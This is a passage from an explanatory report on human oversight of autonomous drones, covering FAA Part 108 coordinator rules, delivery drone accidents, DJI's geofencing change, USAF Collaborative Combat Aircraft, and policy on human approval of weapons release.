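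If the wind rises to 14 m/s during the delivery, the return takes 12 minutes and the reserve falls to less than one minute. An alarm set at 30 per cent charge would sound when the drone was already more than halfway home. Software that recalculates the whole return would warn of this while the drone was still over the customer's garden, when the coordinator or the drone could still choose a closer landing site.

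DroneUp, a US drone delivery company, describes onboard software with 44 such safety policies. They cover three stages of low battery, five seconds without a satellite position, and the health of each motor. They work without a connection to the company's servers. Its operators send high-level commands such as hold, land, return home or fly to a waypoint. In an emergency, these commands are more useful than choosing a heading, because each one starts a complete manoeuvre that ends in a known state.

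### When the radio link fails

A drone that loses its link follows a procedure stored before take-off until the link comes back or the flight ends. It may continue, circle, return home or land at a chosen site. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a summary of a project for the research organisation MITRE, reported that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made it hard for controllers to predict where a drone would go. The standards body RTCA has since published common guidance, DO-400. When Unmanned Airspace published *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, the FAA still had to consider DO-400 before it could become official.

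Under Part 108, companies would have to show that they have adequate radio coverage and a procedure for when they lose it. According to Pilot Institute, the proposal would also rule out unlicensed radio links except in the least populated areas. DroneUp strongly supports the restriction, because nobody can guarantee that an unlicensed frequency will be free of interference.

The stored procedure has to work for a whole fleet at once, since a network failure can cut off every drone in the area. If 20 drones return to a base with four landing pads, and each landing takes a minute, the last four have to wait four minutes. The drone in the example could stay up that long in the lighter wind but not in the stronger one. A company that tested its lost-link procedure on one drone at a time would not discover this problem.

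### How many drones for one coordinator

The proposal sets no general limit on how many drones one coordinator may oversee. The manufacturer's manual would state the ratio of drones to coordinators, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case. According to a white paper from Autonomy Global (2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. A delivery company with a permit, the simpler form of approval, could have a fleet of up to 100 drones, but that limit doesn't determine how many people oversee them.

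Emergency conditions matter far more than normal ones. If each drone needs a person's attention for three minutes once every ten flight hours, a coordinator with 20 drones has two such events an hour, or six minutes of work. The chance that another drone needs help during any one event is about 9 per cent. With 100 drones, the work rises to 30 minutes an hour and the chance of an overlap to nearly 40 per cent.

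Those figures assume that problems occur independently. A thunderstorm may affect all 20 drones at once. If the coordinator spends three minutes on each, the last one waits 57 minutes, almost three times as long as its battery lasts. A ratio based on average workload would therefore be misleading. Either one command must be able to land or recall the whole group, or each drone must be able to reach safety without help.

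Air traffic control is another limit. Lacher, an expert, told UST Media that before pilots carry out a controller's instruction, they judge whether they can do so safely. He thought that inventing a machine to make that judgement would be a significant task. A coordinator who has to make that judgement for several drones at once needs to know each one's situation, knowledge that automation otherwise makes unnecessary.

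### What the operating record shows

Delivery companies have published more about how far their drones have flown than about how often staff intervene. Zipline says its drones have flown more than 100 million miles without a serious injury. If that is accurate, the true rate is probably below one serious injury per 33 million miles. But many of those flights crossed thinly populated areas, so the rate over an American suburb could be higher.

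In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed in light rain at a test site in Oregon. False readings from their height sensors led the software to treat them as landed and cut power to the propellers. A fall from 60 m takes three and a half seconds, so a person with a joystick would have had almost no chance to help. As with MCAS, an independent check on the sensor would have protected better than a quick human response.

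In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one soon after the other. Drones in a fleet share maps and software, so if one fails to avoid an obstacle, the next may too. A coordinator who learned of the first crash in time could have saved the second drone by ordering it to hold or turn back.

A landing can do damage even when it goes to plan. In 2022, a drone from Wing, Google's sister company, made a precautionary landing on a power line in Queensland, Australia, and about 2,000 homes lost electricity. The software had a procedure for ending the flight but lacked adequate information about what was below the drone.

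Part 108 would improve the record by requiring companies to report flight hours, unplanned landings, lost links, and any damage above $500. The fact sheet does not list interventions that end without a problem. The FAA should add them, because nobody can set a sensible ratio of drones to coordinators without knowing how often drones need a person to intervene.

### The argument over manual control

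Supporters of the FAA's approach think giving the coordinator a joystick would lead to errors. The coordinator sees the drone only through data and perhaps a camera, would rarely practise flying by hand, and isn't watching the other 19 drones while steering one. The drone would also respond late. If the coordinator takes half a second to react to a cable on the video feed, and the link adds another half-second, a drone flying at 25 m/s travels 25 m before it responds.

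Opponents of the ban see manual control as the last defence when the automation fails. Drone U's *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments from a drone school, accepts that automation should have priority but recommends keeping a manual override for degraded conditions. Operators also told the FAA that the ban would exclude work they already do safely under manual control.

A counter-proposal published on DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 unchanged and add a separate option for low-risk flights. On those flights, a certificated pilot would remain in charge and could use an ordinary controller or a simple programmed route, as in a mapping mission.

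The accidents are better evidence for good emergency commands than for a joystick. "Hold", "return" and "land now" would work over a slow link, and a coordinator could send them to many drones. The FAA's proposed ban on manual steering therefore seems reasonable for a delivery fleet, provided those commands are available and the drone can follow them after a fault. The ban makes less sense for an inspector who flies one drone slowly around a bridge and uses skill to choose each metre of the path, and the separate regulatory route would suit that work.

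### The missing certificate

The FAA says it did not propose requiring a pilot certificate mainly because drones and their control systems vary too much for a standard course, and because their safety depends mostly on technology. The agency made a similar argument when it left a practical flying test out of Part 107.

DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" a vague substitute for an established standard. AUVSI disagrees and argues that the two defined roles create clear lines of accountability. Although Drone U supports manual override, it also prefers approving the organisation to certifying each pilot.

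Under the proposed rule, a photographer with a two-pound drone would still have to pass a federal exam, while a coordinator overseeing a 1,320-pound crop sprayer would not. The FAA could give coordinators a short written exam on airspace, weather and right-of-way rules, which are the same for every control system. The FAA is right that one test can't cover all those systems, so the company would teach the particular aircraft. The exam would cost little and give the FAA a check on staff that doesn't depend on the employer's judgement.

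### Who gives way to whom

Drones now give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applied. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists them:

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device
- it is in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Class B or C)
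- it is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- it is over one of the most densely populated areas, defined by a group of at least 2,500 people within half a mile

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments dealt with right of way. The National Agricultural Aviation Association objected in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposal's provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft. Daleo reports similar fears from private pilots' and airline pilots' associations.

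The practical objection is that a pilot cannot give way to a drone he hasn't seen. A helicopter at 100 knots and a drone at 25 m/s approach each other head-on at 76 m/s. If the pilot spots the drone at 400 m, he has about five seconds, the same time TCAS's designers allowed for a pilot just to start responding. The drone may not detect the helicopter either, because outside the excepted areas the proposal does not require it to find aircraft that aren't broadcasting. In that situation, a right-of-way rule would do little to prevent a collision, though it would help to assign blame afterward.

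Drones would also have priority in "shielded" areas, within 50 feet of structures such as power lines, railways and bridges. The FAA considers crewed aircraft extremely unlikely there, though crop-spraying aeroplanes and power-line inspection helicopters do fly that close.

Supporters of the change answer that crewed aircraft could carry a transmitter. Many commenters wanted the FAA to require one at low altitude and were very interested in cheap portable devices. A smaller group replied that drone operators should bear more of the cost and fit equipment that detects all aircraft. Others thought such equipment was too expensive and unproven. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to pilots.

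On 28 January 2026 the agency reopened comments on these subjects for 14 days. It asked which devices were available, how soon others could reach the market, and whether the devices should warn the pilot when they stop working. Without a warning, a crew whose transmitter had failed would not know it had lost priority. A crew flying over open country with the wrong transponder settings, as the Army helicopter had in the Washington collision, would also lose priority. The helicopter itself would have kept priority because of the airspace it was in.

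Portable transmitters with a failure warning seem the best solution, because they give the drone the information it needs to avoid the aircraft. Until most low-flying aircraft carry them, crewed aircraft should keep the right of way. That rule wouldn't help a drone detect a helicopter, but it would make the companies that want to fly drones in the same airspace responsible for solving the problem.

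Congress told the FAA to publish a proposal by September 2024 and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal. The proposal came 11 months late. The FAA sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). A report from Congress's audit office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The rule was still under review when its 7 December deadline passed (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

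### DJI gives a decision back to the pilot

While the FAA was preparing a rule under which people would oversee drone flights without steering, DJI, a Chinese company and the largest drone maker, was letting pilots decide again whether to enter restricted areas. For years its drones had used geofencing, which compares a drone's satellite position with a stored map and stops it from entering those areas. In the United States, a DJI drone would not take off near a major airport unless its owner had the company's permission to unlock the zone.

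In January 2025 DJI replaced these enforced zones with warnings, based on FAA maps, that the pilot can dismiss. The FAA had never required geofencing, and DJI argued that the operator bears final responsibility under the law and that the authorities now have Remote ID, a signal that identifies drones in flight.

The enforced zones had caused problems for people with permission to fly. A fire or police crew with FAA approval might still have to wait for the manufacturer to unlock its drone. A private company was also deciding where people could fly, using maps that did not always match the law.

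A careless pilot can quickly dismiss a warning. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that substantial evidence showed geofencing had made aviation safer. Part 107 pilots have at least passed an exam on airspace, but many hobbyists know little about it.

Four days before DJI announced the change, one of its drones hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and punctured its wing. The drone's pilot had flown it more than 2 km towards a wildfire, into airspace the FAA had closed, and lost sight of it. His lawyers said he had relied on the geofencing, which did not stop him. Temporary closures like this one can appear within hours, so a geofencing map that works well around airports may give drone pilots false confidence near a fire.

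DJI could have kept an enforced barrier around busy airports, let certificated pilots lift it immediately, and recorded who did so. That would have stopped most accidental intrusions without making a fire crew wait for DJI's approval.

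## Combat drones that fly themselves and the decision to use weapons

Under Part 108, a delivery company's coordinator would give drones simple commands and leave the flying to software. The US Air Force is buying armed jet drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), that work in much the same way. They accompany crewed fighters, whose pilots direct them with short orders. Because the drones carry missiles, a person or the software also has to decide when to fire.

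In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force ordered two drone models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). It wants more than 150 drones by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Each costs roughly a third as much as a traditional fighter, Seck (2026) reports in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*.

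### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Each drone runs two separate kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable, within its limits and safe to fly. Mission autonomy chooses the tactics, such as where to patrol and how to approach an enemy aircraft. The AIAA compares flight autonomy's tasks to an army private's and most of mission autonomy's tasks to a lieutenant's.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, explained how mission software and flight software divide the work in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. If an operator orders a take-off, the mission software passes the order to the flight software, which flies the take-off. The two communicate through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so any compliant mission program should work on any compliant aircraft.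 According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, programs can be swapped in hours. Shield AI, which makes a mission program called Hivemind, says it needs weeks to get the program working on a new type of aircraft.

The main engineering reason for the split is that tactics have to change much faster than flight controls safely can. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) describes the goal of flying a mission, criticising the software and getting an improved version the next day. Engineers should not revise an inner loop that quickly. Airlines had to remove the A320's L104 software from aircraft around the world, even though it was a safety upgrade.

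The split also lets suppliers compete. The Air Force has contracts with six suppliers for mission software and plans to pick a main one by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the crews' needs.

Separate software doesn't make the two layers independent, however. A mission program can send a stable drone into another aircraft's path. It can also change the drone's mass and balance by firing a weapon. Suppose a 3,000 kg drone fires a 160 kg missile carried one metre ahead of its centre of gravity. The centre of gravity then moves back by 160/2,840 of a metre, or almost 6 cm. If the flight software still assumes that the missile is on board, it will control the drone using the wrong mass and centre of gravity.

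### Flight tests and a crash

On the YFQ-44A's first flight, in autumn 2025, the operator pressed a button and then supervised as the drone flew its planned path and landed. Anduril told Janes that nobody was flying it remotely with a stick and throttle.

In February 2026, mission software took control of two drones, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, in flight. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that a ground operator sent commands to Sidekick, a Collins Aerospace program that directed the YFQ-42A, and that the drone carried out commands for more than four hours. On 24 February, the YFQ-44A flew under the Hivemind program and then switched to Anduril's own program without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

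Fighter pilots have also directed drones from the cockpit. *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes how an F-22 pilot had an older jet drone change waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated attacks. By October, an F-22 pilot was giving high-level directives to Anduril's drone (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The drone's own software interpreted the orders and flew the manoeuvres (曾, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*).

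In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) described several drones flying in formation under Hivemind and practising tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The Air Force also planned to fly its drones with crewed aircraft in a large exercise called Emerald Flag (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the drones are undergoing their largest evaluation so far.

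Almost all of this information comes from the Air Force and its suppliers, who announce milestones but not how often a person had to correct the software. In early 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the drones, compared the software to a student pilot who still has to show that he can stay in his airspace and avoid other aircraft. His unit has run an exercise in which its airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled every flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

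The only publicly reported crash, which was unrelated to tactics, happened on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A went down shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the drone's weight and centre of gravity. Flights had resumed by 21 May with changed software.

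The company gave no figures, but such an error matters. Stall speed rises with the square root of weight, so an aircraft 20 per cent heavier than the weight used by its software will stall at a speed about 10 per cent higher than calculated. A centre of gravity too far back makes the nose harder to control. An operator whose commands are "take off" and "patrol here" cannot correct either problem. The drone's flight software therefore needs the same kind of scrutiny as an airliner's, even though the drone carries no one.

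### Learned pilots in an F-16 and a Gripen

Two test programmes have used learned software, trained by practice instead of written rule by rule, to fly crewed fighters. One, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to fly experimental control software. In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. A learned agent had already beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a 2020 simulator contest.

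The learned software made the pilot's stick and throttle inputs, choosing from moment to moment how hard to turn and roll, while conventional flight controls still moved the control surfaces. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

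Safety pilots on board could disengage the software independently, and they never had to do so in the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence that the agents behaved well, but being able to disengage them offered little protection during the closest passes. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were just over a second apart at 2,000 feet, and a pilot who noticed a mistake then would probably have reacted too late. Most of the safety had to come from limits the team set before the flight and from the gradual build-up.

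In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter. Centaur made three flights between 28 May and 3 June, the last against a real Gripen D. It controlled a higher layer than the X-62A's agents did. The aircraft fought at long range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles, and Centaur chose the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The pilot could take back control and still decided whether to shoot. Adding an agent was easier because Saab had built the Gripen E with its flight-critical software separate from its mission software.

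A safety pilot has much more time to react at long range. Two fighters 80 km apart and closing at 600 m/s take more than two minutes to meet. But a bad tactic is harder to recognise than a bad turn. If the software steers away from the enemy, it may be making a mistake, or it may be forcing an incoming missile to run out of energy. A pilot who can't tell the difference has the authority to intervene but no good basis for deciding whether to do so.

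Neither programme shows that AI pilots are better than human pilots. DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights, and three flights are far too few to measure Centaur's reliability.

### Georgia Tech's two automated pilots

A pilot who hands the flying to software can give more attention to the mission but may pay less attention to what the aircraft is doing. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) tested this at the Georgia Institute of Technology in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. An automated pilot flew a simulated surveillance aircraft, and each participant played a crew member who had to identify and classify ships while the aircraft avoided damage from hostile ones. The researchers were interested in missions whose crews have no pilot training.

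The experiment compared two automated pilots, each at low and high workload. The simpler one followed a search pattern, and the participant had to click on a new waypoint to keep the aircraft away from enemy ships. The more complex one also accepted waypoints but changed course on its own to stay out of range of enemy weapons. It used control barrier functions, a form of run-time assurance that limits how fast the aircraft may approach a danger.

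A simple version of such a limit is:

closing speed ≤ k(d − R)

Here d is the distance to the ship, R is the range of its weapons and k sets how early the software steps in. Take R = 10 km, k = 0.02 per second and an aircraft flying at 100 m/s. At 20 km the limit on closing speed is 200 m/s, so the software does nothing. At 15 km the limit is 100 m/s and begins to matter. At 12 km it is 40 m/s, so the aircraft must point at least 66 degrees away from the ship. At 10 km the aircraft can fly around the edge but no closer.

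Such detours take time, and the experiment found both effects, less damage and longer missions. The researchers combined the two in one score:

score = (2 − D/D_max − T/T_max)/2

D is damage and T is time. A participant with 20 per cent of the maximum damage and 60 per cent of the maximum time would score 0.6, as would one with no damage and 80 per cent of the maximum time. Most crews would much prefer the second flight, so the score probably undervalues collision avoidance.

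The clearest benefit was consistency. The table shows the spread of the middle half of the scores and the share of participants who, under high workload, correctly answered a question about the situation.

| Workload | Automated pilot | Spread of scores | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Waypoints only | 0.083 | – |
| Low | Collision avoidance | 0.069 | – |
| High | Waypoints only | 0.163 | 70.3% |
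| High | Collision avoidance | 0.057 | 44.4% |

Participants' awareness fell as workload rose, and under high workload it was lower with the more complex automated pilot than with the simpler one. Participants using the simpler one had to track enemy ships themselves to avoid being hit, while the others could leave that to the software. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in where people looked, so someone watching the crew might not notice the loss of awareness.

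Agbeyibor and colleagues reported the percentages but not the number of participants, so it is hard to know how much of the gap was due to chance. Fighter pilots might also do better than people without flight training. Still, the result is consistent with the 2014 review of automation experiments. The researchers recommend an automated pilot that adapts to keep the person involved.

Their finding makes one of Helfrich's observations less reassuring. He told a panel that pilots who first worked with the drones wanted to see every detail and control everything. As they got more comfortable, their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that", as Seck quotes him. That attitude is healthy for steering, since a pilot flying one fighter cannot also follow the throttle settings of several drones. But a pilot's comfort with the drones is a poor guide to what the pilot needs to see before approving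 a missile launch.

Jensen wants crews to be able to ask a large language model after a flight why the drone acted as it did. That could help them learn how the drone tends to behave, provided the explanation identifies what actually caused the software's behavior and isn't merely plausible. An explanation after the flight would come too late to help with a decision to fire.

### Who fires the missile

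The YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 missile at a target that existed only in software. Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* dates the announcement to 15 July 2026. In December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that General Atomics' drone, the YFQ-42, had launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay.

In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will make every decision to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White says the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

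The two statements are compatible if the parameters are narrow. A pilot might approve one shot at one aircraft in the next 30 seconds and leave the drone to get into position, open the bay and release the missile. If the parameters were "any hostile aircraft in this area for the next 20 minutes", the software would be choosing the targets. Because the Air Force's promise depends on how narrow the parameters are, it should say how narrow they have to be.

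The Air Force's promise also includes human command of the drone "at all times", which nobody can guarantee when an enemy is jamming the radio. In *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), Shield AI presents the ability to keep working without a data link as one of Hivemind's strengths. A drone that has lost its link can still fly home or continue a patrol, but to keep the promise, it would have to hold its fire unless a person had already approved the specific target.

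### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon policy is looser than the Air Force's promise. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, although people often say it does.

The 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Broadly, the directive treats the main cases like this:

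| Weapon | Who selects the target | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Operator | No |
| Automatic gun defending a ship against missiles | Software, with an operator supervising | No |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognises | Software | Before development and again before use |

Senior officials can approve the drone in the last row after a review, which the deputy secretary can waive if there is an urgent military need. The main safeguards are that review, realistic testing, trained operators and compliance with the law of war.

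Much of the policy depends on the word "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, and that exercising judgement over the use of force is different from controlling the weapon manually. For example, a ship's captain can exercise judgement by deciding when to switch on an automatic gun. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both torpedoes and drones, but it makes the requirement hard to enforce, because an official who finds human approval inconvenient can argue that a lower level of judgement is appropriate.

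Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The matter is getting more urgent because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials now have deadlines for working out the details. The rule that CCA drones leave weapons release to people applies to only one programme, and the Air Force could relax it without changing the directive.

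### The last stretch in Ukraine

In Ukraine, small explosive drones already fly the last part of an attack by themselves. Operators normally steer them by live video, but jammers near the target can break the radio link, and so can hills and buildings as the drone descends. The operator then loses the picture just before impact.

Self-guidance solves this with fairly simple software. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. The software stores what that part of the image looks like, finds it in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

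The drone takes over guidance here, but a person still chooses the target. Under the American definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, much like a homing missile. But the operator's choice can go out of date. A drone at 25 m/s takes 40 seconds to cover the last kilometre, enough time for a civilian car at 10 m/s to travel 400 m. If the link has failed, the operator cannot call off the attack. The software can also lose the marked vehicle behind trees and then start tracking a similar one that no one chose.

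A shorter last stretch reduces both risks. The same drone covers 300 m in 12 seconds. Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect, so the operator can see the video until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but where it works, a person can stay in control without losing the drone to jamming.

Software that recognises tanks could also choose which one to attack. A drone that can already follow a marked tank might need little new hardware for this, but the change in authority would be much larger, because the operator would be approving a type of target in an area without having seen the particular one.

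### The case for a human decision, and its limits

The legal argument for a human decision starts from the rules for attacks, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building. But to judge whether their deaths would be excessive, someone must also judge the military value of the attack, which depends on a commander's plans and on events elsewhere.

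The decision to fire also depends on context. A soldier may be trying to surrender, or an ambulance may have stopped beside a targeted tank. A person can miss these things too, but a recognition program detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Run-time assurance has a similar limit, since it protects only against dangers its designers specified, but here the machine itself causes the harm.

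People who want humans to decide when to use weapons also worry that nobody will be responsible for an unlawful attack. A court cannot punish software, and the operator may not have foreseen what it would do. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander who launches one is responsible, as with a torpedo. That argument holds when the commander can predict roughly what the weapon will attack, but it gets weaker as the search area, search time and range of possible targets grow.

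The strongest case against requiring human approval for every use of a weapon comes from defence. Suppose 20 missiles fly low towards a ship at 300 m/s and its radar first detects them 25 km away. The crew has about 83 seconds, or about four seconds per missile, before allowing for the time the ship's own weapons need. Navies have used automatic close-range guns against this threat for decades. The targets are fast objects heading straight for the ship, so deciding to fire requires less judgement than it would in a town, though friendly aircraft can still be at risk.

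Jamming is a weaker argument for autonomy in attacks than in other functions. A Mitchell Institute proposal in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that future drones must work without dependable links, but it still calls for flight leads to verify and consent to any use of weapons. When the link is broken, a drone can meet both requirements only if it has consent beforehand or holds its fire. Holding fire may lose an engagement, which would put an air force at a disadvantage against an enemy without such a rule. But that disadvantage would justify building better links or giving narrow advance permission before it would justify letting the drone search for its own targets.

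It would therefore be sensible to allow automatic fire against incoming weapons, with a person supervising and able to stop it. For attacks, a person should choose the particular target, and permission to fire should expire before the situation is likely to have changed. Broader autonomy should have to meet a much higher standard of proof, especially where civilians may be present.

### Approval in a few seconds

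Human approval may be a weak safeguard if the person has little time and sees only what the machine displays. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and a British inquiry found that their training stressed fast reactions and trust in the system. A person approved the launch but had little independent information for checking the classification.

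People can also misread correct data from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Removing the crew from the decision would have prevented that mistake, but software would not necessarily have recognised an airliner more reliably.

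A useful test of whether an operator is really deciding is whether their answer would have changed if the facts had been different. Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks and 50 of them are wrong. An operator who rejects 2 per cent of all recommendations, regardless of whether they are wrong, stops one wrong attack and 19 valid ones. That operator's review adds nothing of value, even though the records list a human approval or refusal for each attack. An operator who rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones stops 30. The value of the review depends on the difference between the rejection rates for wrong and valid attacks, which cannot be worked out from the overall rejection rate alone.

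Armed forces could measure that gap in exercises by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations at realistic speed and workload. If fighter pilots supervising several drones caught hardly any, the Air Force could not count their approval as a safeguard. It would have to give them more time, fewer drones or information that does not pass through the software making the recommendations.

A decision made earlier can be better than one made at the last moment. A pilot who studies an area before the flight, confirms that no civilian aircraft will be there and authorises fire on one identified group may exercise more judgement than a pilot who presses "approve" within three seconds. But the earlier decision is sound only while those facts hold, so the permission needs a time limit, after which the drone must hold fire.
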